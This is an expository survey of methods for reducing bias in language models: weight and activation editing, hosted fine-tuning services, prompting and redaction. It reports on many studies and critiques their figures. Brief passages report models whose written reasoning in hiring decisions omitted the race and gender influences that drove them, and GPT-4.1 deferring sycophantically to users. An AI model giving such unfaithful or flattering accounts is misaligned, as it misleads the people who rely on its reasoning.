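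Correcting a reward model requires access to that model, but not to the language model being trained. Applying a length penalty requires only the reward model's scores, while holding neurons fixed requires its weights. A developer can therefore correct the preference data with an open reward model, then send the pairs to a company that trains a closed model on them.

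## Editing weights and activations directly

Besides training a model, someone who has its weights can do arithmetic on them, rewrite a few of them, or leave them unchanged and edit the activations while the model runs. These edits often need very little data, but some damage a model far more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

### Subtracting a bias

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on some task:

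τ = θ_tuned − θ_original

Here θ is the full list of weights. To remove a bias, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to be more biased, calculates τ, and moves the original the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_original − λτ

The number λ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a toy model has three weights and scores job applicants on their experience, education and whether they have a male name.

| | Experience | Education | Male name |
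|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Biased copy | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Difference τ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Original minus τ | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the advantage of a male name, but it also makes experience count for less, because the biased examples favoured experienced men and training on them raised both weights. The new male-name weight is exactly zero only by chance. If training had raised it by 0.8, the new weight would be −0.3, a bias against men. Developers therefore try several values of λ on validation data.

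Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on toxic internet comments until 57 per cent of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model cut its toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments worked less well, leaving 1.8 per cent of outputs toxic and perplexity at 17.2.

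Newer chat models have fared much worse. In *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025), subtracting a vector for stereotyped answers reduced bias in most models but also cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on COPA from 94 to 60 per cent. In COPA, the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Llama's score on yes-or-no reading questions fell by 23 points. The three other models tested lost 11 to 15 points on the reading questions and 13 to 34 on COPA, whereas SFT and DPO changed scores on these two tests by at most 2 points.

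The strength of the edit probably explains part of the contrast. Ilharco and colleagues tuned λ, while the formula in *BiasFreeBench* subtracts the whole vector. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measures the effect of strength in image models, using vectors transferred from other models. At λ = 1, the edit lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by 35.2 points and scores on two general tests by 4.5 and 6.7 points. At λ = 0.5, the drops were 23.0 points on the unwanted task and 1.0 and 1.7 points on the general tests. Halving the strength thus kept about two thirds of the intended effect and a quarter of the damage. Beyond λ = 1, the edit harmed wanted and unwanted abilities at the same rate.

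The other likely cause is overlap, as with experience in the toy model. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for simple classification tasks, that subtraction can remove one task and spare others that are unrelated to it or contradict it. Stereotyped and ordinary answers are related, because a model needs the same reading skills to write either. However, *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) reports that with a suitable λ, task vectors narrowed gaps between groups without a significant loss of accuracy, in models of up to 7 billion weights.

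### Changing a few chosen weights

A more cautious approach is to edit only the parts of the model that matter most for the bias. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, traced the preference for stereotyped sentences mainly to the first and last few layers. They then trained small "editor" networks to calculate changes to one matrix in each chosen layer. The editor works from pairs of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined". Its training minimises

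loss = debiasing loss + λ × retention loss

The debiasing loss measures how differently the edited model treats the two sentences. The retention loss measures how much the edit changes the probability of a nonsense version ("Girls tend to be more fish than boys"), which should stay the same. Editing the last layers harmed the model's language less than editing the first.

In Llama 3 8B, the StereoSet stereotype score for gender fell from 72.3 to 49.2, close to the ideal of 50. The language score fell from 95.8 to 82.4, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "little to no impact" on language modelling. StereoSet's combined score still rose from about 53 to 81, so the model improved overall by that measure.

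The editor calculated each edit from the test sentences, so these scores measure how well it repairs the cases it is given. A second test replaced the key words with synonyms, which better measures how well the edits carry over to new wording. Scores moved closer to 50 in eight of twelve cases, but Mistral 7B's gender score rose from 48.2 to 58.2. Before any edit, all four models' gender scores on the synonyms were already within 5 points of 50, so much of the original bias seems to have depended on particular words. BiasEdit was tested only on sentence probabilities, so its effect on written answers is unknown.

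### Repairs with a guarantee

*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs one bad output at a time. Its method starts from a prompt that mentions a group of people and a continuation that a separate classifier, which scores toxicity from 0 to 1, rates as toxic.

1. Find the first point at which the text so far scores above 0.1. Delete each of the last five tokens in turn to see which one contributes most to the score.
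2. Try the model's 30 likeliest tokens at that position and sort them into toxic and acceptable ones.
3. Change the weights so that the likeliest acceptable token outranks the leading toxic ones.
4. Generate the whole continuation again. Keep the change only if the toxicity score has not risen by more than 0.02.

One version of FORGE edits only the model's final matrix, which has a row of weights w for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is w · h, where h is the list of activations at that position, so the edit has to satisfy

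(w_acceptable − w_toxic) · h ≥ 0.1

If the acceptable token scores 3.0 and the toxic one 3.4, the edit has to raise the difference from −0.4 to at least 0.1. Nothing after the final matrix changes the scores, so a solver can meet this condition exactly while making the smallest change it can find. The solver must also meet similar conditions that protect earlier repairs and the model's preferred tokens on 50 neutral prompts.

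This version guarantees that the acceptable token beats the listed toxic ones by the margin at each repaired position. A second version edits middle layers and does not guarantee the margin. In both versions, no accepted edit can raise the score of the full continuation by more than 0.02. This does not guarantee harmless text, because the method allows up to 15 edits per prompt, which could in principle add 0.3 to the score. The guarantees also depend on the classifier's scores and do not extend to prompts outside the repair set.

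The two versions still reduced the measured gender bias on 1,886 other prompts by 70 to 99.5 per cent across five models with up to 3 billion weights. Perplexity rose by at most about 20 per cent. For GPT-2, the final-matrix version needed only 16 accepted edits, on 9 prompts.

Some of these reductions in bias largely reflect a fall in toxicity across all groups. The bias measure adds up how far each group's average toxicity lies from the overall average, so if toxicity falls by 70 per cent for every group, measured bias also falls by 70 per cent. This is roughly what happened with the final-matrix version on GPT-2, where toxicity fell by 71 per cent and bias by 72. The other version did more to even out the groups in Llama 3.2 1B, where toxicity fell by 88 per cent and bias by 99.5.

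Fine-tuning on the same few dozen prompts did much worse. LoRA made the bias slightly larger in one model, and training all the weights raised perplexity at least fivefold in every model. Better stopping rules would have avoided some of this. When Hsu and colleagues stopped full fine-tuning of GPT-2 early, bias fell by 83 per cent and perplexity rose by 23 per cent. FORGE's better version cut bias by 94 per cent and raised perplexity by only 3 per cent. But the fine-tuning only taught the models to avoid toxic text, so the comparison doesn't show how well SFT on good answers would have worked.

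### Shifting activations while the model runs

An activation edit leaves the weights alone. The developer runs the model on examples from two groups, averages the activations for each, and takes the difference between the averages. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction u. The edit then changes every activation vector v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The product v · u, called the projection, measures how far v lies along the direction. Setting b = 0 removes that component, while setting b halfway between the two groups' average projections moves every input to a neutral point along the direction.

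Suppose a layer has only two activations, and they average (7, 5) for applications with White names and (4, 1) for those with Black names. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The average projections are 8.2 and 3.2, and their midpoint b is 5.7. An application with activations (8, 3) has a projection of 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.2, which is 1.5 above b. The edit subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (7.1, 1.8). With b = 0, the result would be (3.68, −2.76), which is far from both groups' averages, and later layers may not handle such unusual values well.

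In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that completely removing the directions for race and gender left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, so they used the midpoint instead. They took the directions from artificial examples, scaled them by how much each activation normally varies, and applied the edit at every layer and every token.

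### Hiring decisions in a realistic setting

Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs, using real CVs that differed only in names and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination. The instructions seemed to work when the prompt was short. When the researchers added a job location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page, the gaps in interview rates grew, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

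The table gives the gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the rate was higher for Black applicants. The last column is the edit's effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's text | With Meta's text, after the edit | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
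| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The closed models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed gaps of 7 to 9 points with Meta's text. Deleting its passages about diversity made little difference. Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding removed most of the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent brought it back. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

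In one test, the edit also worked when the CVs had no names and the applicant's race had to be inferred from an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The average gap reached 7.6 points in two models, and the edit reduced it to at most 2.2 points in all four. The directions came from examples unrelated to colleges, so they probably captured something more general than a list of names.

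Gaps in opposite directions cancel in these averages. With individual instructions in the Meta setting, gaps of up to 3.2 points by race and 5.4 by gender remained after the edit. Some of that may be chance, because each instruction had only about 220 pairs.

A larger concern is that the edit changed how many people got interviews. Before the edit, Gemma 3 12B with Meta's text accepted 48 per cent of White applicants and 59 per cent of Black applicants. Afterwards it accepted 67 per cent of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of the bias, but closing the gap would not by itself raise both rates above 59 per cent. The edit evidently also made this model more lenient, which an audit that measured only the gap would not detect.

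Directions do not always transfer so well to new settings. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) looked for representations of race in two smaller models making university admissions decisions. Editing the representation they found in Gemma also cut its bias in hiring by 63 per cent. In Llama 3.2, editing the representation did not meaningfully reduce bias in any new setting. They concluded that a model represents race differently for different decisions. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and another way of finding the direction, so it is unclear from these two studies which result is more typical.

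### Steering only when a detector responds

An edit that runs on every input can also change answers that were fine. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a linear classifier to recognise activations that precede a biased answer, and adds a steering vector only when the classifier detects them. It calculates the vector from 110 pairs of BBQ questions. In each pair, one copy of the question ends with a stereotyped answer and the other with "not enough information".

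In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on BBQ rose from 71 to 90 per cent, and the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 0.136 to 0.015. None of the six models tested lost more than 0.4 points on MMLU. The detector was essential to the gain in accuracy. With the vector always on, Llama's accuracy dropped to 62 per cent, presumably because the vector pushes the model towards "not enough information" even when the text contains the answer.

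FairSteer needs more data than the 110 pairs suggest, because its detector was trained on about 55,000 labelled examples. Most of these came from BBQ, so the BBQ results are not a proper held-out test. Llama's accuracy still rose from 21 to 58 per cent on UnQover, a separate set of questions without a determinable answer. But on CrowS-Pairs, which compares sentence probabilities, its preference for stereotypes fell only from 67.8 to 66.8 per cent. FairSteer therefore seems mainly to make models better at declining to answer when they would have to guess.

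Other methods adjust the strength of the steering instead. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes one that multiplies the steering vector by a number α and tests a range of values for α, because stronger steering makes decisions fairer but less accurate.

### Whether the attribute is really gone

A common objection to removing a direction is that the attribute may remain elsewhere in the activations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed how to edit activations so that the groups' averages are identical, which prevents any linear probe from recovering the attribute.

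However, groups with the same average activations can still differ. Suppose the activations for men are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and those for women are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with equal probability. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no direction to remove. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. A neural network can easily learn this rule, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes readily recover attributes after linear removal.

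*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a stronger method that removed gender from word representations until probes did little better than chance, but it had to discard more of the dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every possible nonlinear probe without damaging the representation is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. The method in the 2026 paper has guarantees, but they hold only under stated conditions about the data.

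How much a recoverable trace of an attribute matters depends on the goal. If a bank must ensure that nobody can infer customers' ethnicity from stored activations, any trace is a failure. For hiring decisions, what matters is whether the model uses the attribute, and matched pairs test that directly. Karvonen and Marks closed most of the gap without trying to erase every trace of race. A surviving trace is still a risk if someone later fine-tunes the model, because the model could learn to use it.

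### When to edit and when to fine-tune

A direct edit makes most sense when a developer has only a few examples, such as a handful of complaints after a release. It also suits a narrow fault in which something has an unwanted influence, such as a name affecting a yes-or-no decision. It is much less suited to teaching a model something it cannot yet do. Qwen's forecasts improved because fine-tuning taught it to treat series differently depending on their persistence, and removing one direction is unlikely to achieve that.

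Edits are also easy to reverse. An operator can switch an activation edit on for hiring and off for medical questions, where a patient's sex may matter. A developer who has kept a task vector can add it back. LoRA is also easy to reverse as long as its matrices stay separate from the model's weights, but undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights.

An edit to the weights produces an ordinary model that standard software can run, though compressing the model may round a small edit away, as in the 4-bit case Ko described. An edit to the activations works only if the operator controls the software that runs the model, which rules out most services that host models for others.

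## Fine-tuning through a hosted service

Some companies that keep a model's weights secret will still train the model on a customer's examples and give that customer private use of the result.

### From examples to a private model

Suppose a bank wants its assistant to stop agreeing with customers' mistaken beliefs about their loans. On OpenAI's service, the bank would go through five steps.

1. Write a file with one example per line, each containing a prompt and the answer the model should give. The minimum is 10 examples, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50.
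2. Set other examples aside for testing.
3. Upload the file and choose a base model and a training method.
4. Choose the number of passes through the data (epochs), the number of examples per update (batch size) and a multiplier for the size of each update, or accept the defaults. For DPO, OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* also lists β, which controls how closely the model stays to the original.
5. Wait for the job to finish, then send prompts to the new model under its private name.

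A small example job in OpenAI's instructions took 15 minutes. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each epoch and keeps the last three, in case the final one has memorised its training examples. The bank gets the loss for each copy, which measures how well the model predicts the target answers but doesn't show how much it still flatters people. The bank would do better to run its own sycophancy test on all three copies and keep the one that does best.

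### Training against a grader

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the target answers with a grader, a program that scores the model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the right answer is A, the user has suggested B, and the grader gives 1 point for A and 0 for B. The model answers A once and B three times, so the average score is 0.25. A common form of this training weights each answer by its score minus the average, which gives the A a weight of +0.75 and each B a weight of −0.25. If all four answers are B, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training with a grader therefore works poorly against a bias that the model shows almost every time, whereas SFT can supply an answer that the model would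 never have produced.

Google Cloud lets customers build a grader from up to 16 scoring functions, which can check for an exact match, use a Gemini model to judge the answer, run the customer's own code or call the customer's own server. For hiring, half the score could depend on whether the decision is correct and half on whether it matches the model's decision on the same CV with the name removed. If a language model does the grading, its biases can enter the training, as a reward model's can.

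A grader can partly replace a custom loss function, but it scores finished answers, so it can penalise a gap in the probability of "yes" only indirectly, through many sampled answers.

### What the customer cannot do

Customers of a closed model cannot write the loss function, inspect activations, edit weights or run the trained model elsewhere. They therefore cannot use some of the gentler methods, such as Han and colleagues' training on the model's current answers, which needs a custom loss and token probabilities.

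Even if the company handed over the LoRA matrices from the training, the customer couldn't use them without the secret weights they modify. The customer keeps only the examples and the test results.

### A small experiment on stereotypes

Kazi (2024) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for a master's thesis, *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, which was posted online in November 2025. Kazi turned both tests into multiple-choice questions. The model picked one of three continuations for StereoSet (stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or irrelevant) and one of two sentences for CrowS-Pairs.

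Kazi trained on only 80 examples from StereoSet, 20 for each of its four types of bias, and 72 from CrowS-Pairs, 8 for each of its nine types. Kazi kept the rest for testing and used OpenAI's default settings throughout. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model chose the stereotyped sentence when the question did not mention stereotypes.

| Test questions | Original | Trained on StereoSet | Trained on CrowS-Pairs |
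|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: gender | 48 | 48 | 41 |
| StereoSet: race | 41 | 24 | 12 |
| StereoSet: profession | 42 | 35 | 28 |
| StereoSet: religion | 37 | 26 | 16 |
| CrowS-Pairs: gender | 21 | 43 | 46 |
| CrowS-Pairs: race | 36 | 36 | 22 |
| CrowS-Pairs: average of nine types | 30 | 38 | 27 |

The results look good on StereoSet, where training on CrowS-Pairs questions worked better than training on StereoSet's own. On CrowS-Pairs, however, training on StereoSet raised the stereotyped share for seven of the nine bias types, and training on either set more than doubled the share for gender. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kazi's conclusion that the fine-tuning was robust and not overfitted.

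The results also depended heavily on the wording of the training examples. When Kazi replaced the CrowS-Pairs examples with paraphrases by GPT-3.5, the stereotyped share rose for all nine types, by 9 to 37 points. Rephrasing 72 examples was enough to reverse the correction, so the fine-tuning had not taught the model much about stereotypes.

Training loss fell to nearly zero for most of the models. With so few questions and one-letter answers, a model can do this by memorising the letters, so the low loss is not evidence that the models learned anything more general.

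Some of the smaller changes could easily be chance. CrowS-Pairs has only 60 pairs about disability, which leaves 52 for testing after 8 are used for training, so the fall in that category from 25 to 19 per cent is a difference of about three answers. The changes for gender are much too large to be chance, but Kazi doesn't report repeating the experiment with different training examples, and with only 8 per type, the choice of examples could affect the results a great deal.

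The comparison has two further problems. Kazi left out every question on which a model picked none of the options, so if the original model declined more often than the trained ones, the percentages cover different questions. On StereoSet, a model can also lower its stereotyped share by picking irrelevant sentences. BERT, an older model in the same thesis, picked irrelevant sentences 74 per cent of the time when asked to identify stereotypes, but Kazi doesn't give this figure for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

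The original model may not have needed correcting. Kazi suggests a stereotyped share of 20 to 50 per cent as a reasonable goal, and the original model was already within that range for every type of bias in both tests. Training on CrowS-Pairs pushed the share below that range on StereoSet's race and religion questions.

When the models were asked directly which CrowS-Pairs sentence was the stereotype, their average score fell from about 71 per cent correct to 68 after fine-tuning. The thesis instead reports a gain of about 40 points, its largest, because it takes the baseline from questions that did not mention stereotypes.

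The experiment does show that a few dozen examples and default settings can move a hosted model's answers a long way in either direction. Chua and colleagues' consistency training, which used the same base model but far more examples and a control, is much better evidence that hosted training can reduce a bias. Nobody can test either set of trained models again, because OpenAI shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo and all its fine-tuned versions on October 23, 2026.

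### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

These customers already have few models left to train. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, for SFT and DPO on text, but OpenAI retired the smallest in October. On the same day it retired o4-mini, the only model that supported reinforcement fine-tuning, so that method has apparently ended early. OpenAI's fine-tuning instructions also include testing models in a dashboard that was due to close on November 30.

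Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. The correction is then lost, because it consists of changes to that model's weights and would not work if added to another's. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 mini as the replacement for fine-tuned GPT-3.5, but does not offer fine-tuning for it.

A customer who changes providers can reuse the old examples, but should first measure the new model's bias. The direction of a bias can differ between models, so examples written to offset one model's bias could worsen another's. Examples with objectively right answers carry over better. Preference pairs may carry over badly if the rejected answers are mistakes that only the old model made.

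The same thing happens at other companies. Google retired its Gemini 1.5 models in September 2025, including the versions that customers had tuned. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, restricts customers' ability to train a base model during the model's "Legacy" period. After the model's end date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Anyone who relies on a bias correction made through a hosted service should therefore plan to redo and retest it every year or two.

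### Why providers restrict fine-tuning

OpenAI says it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because demand is falling. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers saying that newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives.

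This argument is strongest for the most common uses of fine-tuning, such as getting answers in a fixed format, and weaker for bias. A model that follows instructions well may still be biased in ways its instructions don't cover. In the survey of 102 models described earlier, newer models were no less sycophantic than older ones.

Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, much as Perplexity's training undid R1's refusals on political topics. This can happen by accident, when a customer's harmless examples teach the model to comply with everything. A provider that lets outsiders train its model therefore has to check both their data and the resulting models, though no check catches everything. Screening can also hinder work on reducing bias, because examples that correct a prejudice often have to mention it.

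The lines of OpenAI's email that Sawers quotes don't mention safety, so it would be speculation to call safety the reason for the closure. However, safety is a good reason for any provider to offer only a few settings and to prefer large business customers it knows.

### What Google and Amazon still offer

Google offers all three main methods for its closed Gemini models. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists two models that customers can train against a grader, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both from Google's faster and cheaper lines. The trained model runs only on Google's servers, at 1.5 times the base model's price.

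Google Cloud states that its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves out the model's intermediate reasoning, while reinforcement learning trains the reasoning along with the answer. A customer who wants to correct how a model reasons about job applicants would therefore need reinforcement learning. For preference training, Google Cloud strongly recommends SFT on the preferred answers first. This is a sensible precaution, since DPO alone can make even those answers less likely.

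Amazon's range is wider but includes more old models. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed four of Amazon's own Nova language models, seven versions of Meta's Llama, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from 2024. Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) advertises an average accuracy gain of 66 per cent over base models, but a more accurate model is not necessarily less biased. Amazon has since extended the method to open-weight models, and AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* shows how customers can use their own scoring program.

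Customers who want more control over Nova can use a second Amazon service, SageMaker. According to AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025), SageMaker supports DPO and can train all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. But customers who train all the weights have to reserve computing capacity to run the model instead of paying per request.

| Service, December 2026 | Models open to training | Methods | Where the result runs |
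|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for existing customers only | SFT, DPO | OpenAI's servers |
| Google Cloud | Gemini, including 3.5 Flash | SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning | Google's servers |
| AWS | Nova and some other companies' models | SFT and reinforcement learning; DPO for Nova | Amazon's servers |
| Tinker | Open-weight models | Whatever the customer programs, using LoRA | Anywhere |

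Microsoft was also offering SFT, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI models through its own cloud in May 2026.

### Tinker and open-weight models

According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the customer's own program controls training on the Tinker service through four basic commands. The commands generate answers with the model, calculate how the weights should change to reduce the loss, apply that change, and save the model.

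The customer's program can run any code between commands. To train on matched pairs, it could get the model's answers to both versions of a CV, compare the two decisions, and calculate the update from the difference. An ordinary grader receives one answer at a time, so it would need a stored reference for comparison.

Some customers report results that are relevant to bias. Lightning Rod Labs trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to predict events in hospital, such as whether a patient would need dialysis. One of its measures was calibration error, the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to events and how often they happen. If events assigned a probability of 40 per cent happen only 25 per cent of the time, the forecasts are biased upwards. Training reduced calibration error on 500 held-out questions from 0.127 to 0.040, about the same as GPT-5's 0.042. The questions were about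 past cases, so the result doesn't show how well the model would predict events in a working hospital.

Researchers at Stanford used Tinker to make hidden influences on a model's answers easier to detect. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b when its reasoning helped another model predict how its answer would change if the input changed. Two rounds of training raised the accuracy of these predictions from 68 to 84 per cent on 800 held-out examples, though the researchers ran the experiment only once. The method could help detect bias in cases like Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decisions, where the written reasoning left out the influence of race and gender, but it doesn't remove the bias.

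Control over the training method can also limit side effects. An MIT team that used Tinker to try out ideas taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. Ordinary SFT lowered the model's average score on six unrelated tests from 65.5 to 56.0 per cent. Another method, in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by expert demonstrations, taught the new skill better and left the average at 65.4 per cent.

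The largest practical difference is that customers can download any version of the model they have saved. They can combine it with the base model, whose weights are public, and run the result on their own hardware. They can then inspect its activations, edit it directly and test the exact copy that people will use. The corrected model would keep working even if Thinking Machines closed the service. But customers have to write the training program themselves and use an open-weight model, which will usually be some months behind the best closed ones.

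## Reducing bias without changing the weights

Someone who can only send text to a model and read its answers can try to reduce bias by rewriting the prompt, removing information from it, or generating several answers and choosing among them. With access to token probabilities, they can also correct those probabilities before using them to choose an answer.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest method is to instruct the model to avoid the bias, which has had mixed results. A warning halved Qwen's overreaction in some of the forecasting tests, but instructions against discrimination failed once Karvonen and Marks made their hiring prompts realistic.

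In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, each in eight versions that covered two genders and four racial groups. A ninth version left out race and gender to show what the model would decide without that information.

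The table shows how far, on average, the answers moved from the answers to this blind version, measured in log-odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50 per cent chance of "yes". From there, a shift of 1.34 raises the chance to 79 per cent or lowers it to 21, and a shift of 3.85 raises it to 98 per cent or lowers it to 2.

| Prompt that mentions race and gender | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
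| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, given later in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly narrowed the gaps between groups, but they moved the answers further from those given to the blind prompts. Qwen, for example, became more likely to say yes to everyone. A matched-pair audit would detect the narrower gaps but not this change. The extra text may explain part of the change, because the blind prompts apparently contained no instruction. Also, a large shift in log-odds makes little difference to a decision that was already nearly certain.

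An instruction can also overcorrect a bias. In 60 disputes between two people, GPT-4.1 leaned 9.3 units of log-odds towards whichever side the user claimed. When told not to be sycophantic, it leaned 5.9 units against the user.

### The direction of a bias and its size

Sivakumar and colleagues found that the pattern of gender stereotypes in a model's token probabilities also appears in its written answers, with correlations of at least 0.94 in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. On their measure, selection bias, a model that picks the mechanic in 80 per cent of sentences with "he" and 50 per cent with "she" scores +30 points for mechanics.

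The correlation can be high even if the bias shrinks. Suppose three occupations have selection biases of +40, +10 and −30, and a prompt halves them to +20, +5 and −15. The correlation between the biases before and after is exactly 1. Similarly, Llama 3 70B's average bias, ignoring signs, fell from 21.96 to 9.88 points when it answered written questions, but it still associated largely the same jobs with men and the same jobs with women. Falcon's average hardly changed, falling from 29.5 to 28.2 points.

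The developers' instruction training had also left the pattern in place. For both Mistral and Falcon, the biases of the base version correlated at 0.98 or more with those of the instruction-trained version.

Solved examples in the prompt changed the size of the bias more than its pattern. Without examples, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 27.8 points. Adding 100 examples that fitted the stereotypes raised this to 30.6, while adding 100 that contradicted them lowered it to 20.6. A balanced mixture lowered it to 18.3 but also cut accuracy on unambiguous sentences from 95 to 83 per cent. The lowest figure, 15.1, came from examples that contradicted the stereotypes and featured the most biased occupations most often. The correlation with the original biases never fell below 0.90.

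Other prompts had more varied effects on the same model.

| Prompt for Llama 3 8B | Average bias | Accuracy | Correlation with original bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 94.9 | 0.98 |
| General instruction against bias | 25.8 | 94.2 | 0.96 |
| Neutral placeholders first | 5.7 | 90.3 | 0.69 |
| Opposite stereotype, "all" | 18.1 | 87.9 | −0.62 |
| Opposite stereotype, "most" | 9.3 | 96.0 | −0.47 |

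The placeholder method involves first asking the question using neutral terms and then restoring the original ones. The last two prompts assert the reverse of a stereotype, for example that all or most drummers are women. Irrelevant statements, such as "all people are alive", left the bias at about 29 points, so the content of the assertion mattered. The negative correlations mean that the bias reversed for many occupations.

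No prompt worked consistently across models. With placeholders, the correlation stayed at 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. Asserting the opposite stereotypes left Falcon at 0.87 but pushed Llama 3 70B to −0.80, nearly reversing its original bias. Sivakumar and colleagues suspect that models with stronger reasoning respond better to such prompts, but four models are too few to tell. They conclude that developers need to make the pretrained model fairer. That follows if the aim is to change the pattern of bias, but the right prompt may still help a lot if a user mainly cares about the size of the bias.

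### Removing the attribute from the input

Never showing the model the attribute is more reliable. Redaction works only if the model sees only the redacted text. In the last row of Christian and Mazor's table, the original text was still in the conversation, and the model's answers stayed far from the blind answers. If a company's software removes the applicant's race before it sends the prompt, an explicit mention of race cannot affect the decision.

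Christian and Mazor also tried leaving the redaction to the model, giving it a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24 per cent of cases and Qwen in 30 per cent. Of Qwen's calls, 78 per cent still contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers supplied the answer to a properly redacted prompt, both models mostly adopted it, and no group still had a significant advantage. Ordinary software that redacts every prompt therefore seems safer than relying on the model to do it.

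Redaction also reduced sycophancy when the two sides of a dispute were labelled "Person D" and "Person Q". But GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict more often when it favoured the user (83 per cent) than when it did not (76 per cent). Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy. The difference shows that the model deferred selectively, but a gap of seven percentage points is not enough to show that it did so knowingly.

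Other details can also reveal the attribute, which is a harder problem. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral CVs into 4,000 versions that hinted at one of Singapore's ethnic groups and at a gender, without using names. Models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Such details could change hiring results. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender could also still be inferred from anonymised German CVs written by language models. A company could delete these details as well, but a second language may be a qualification for the job.

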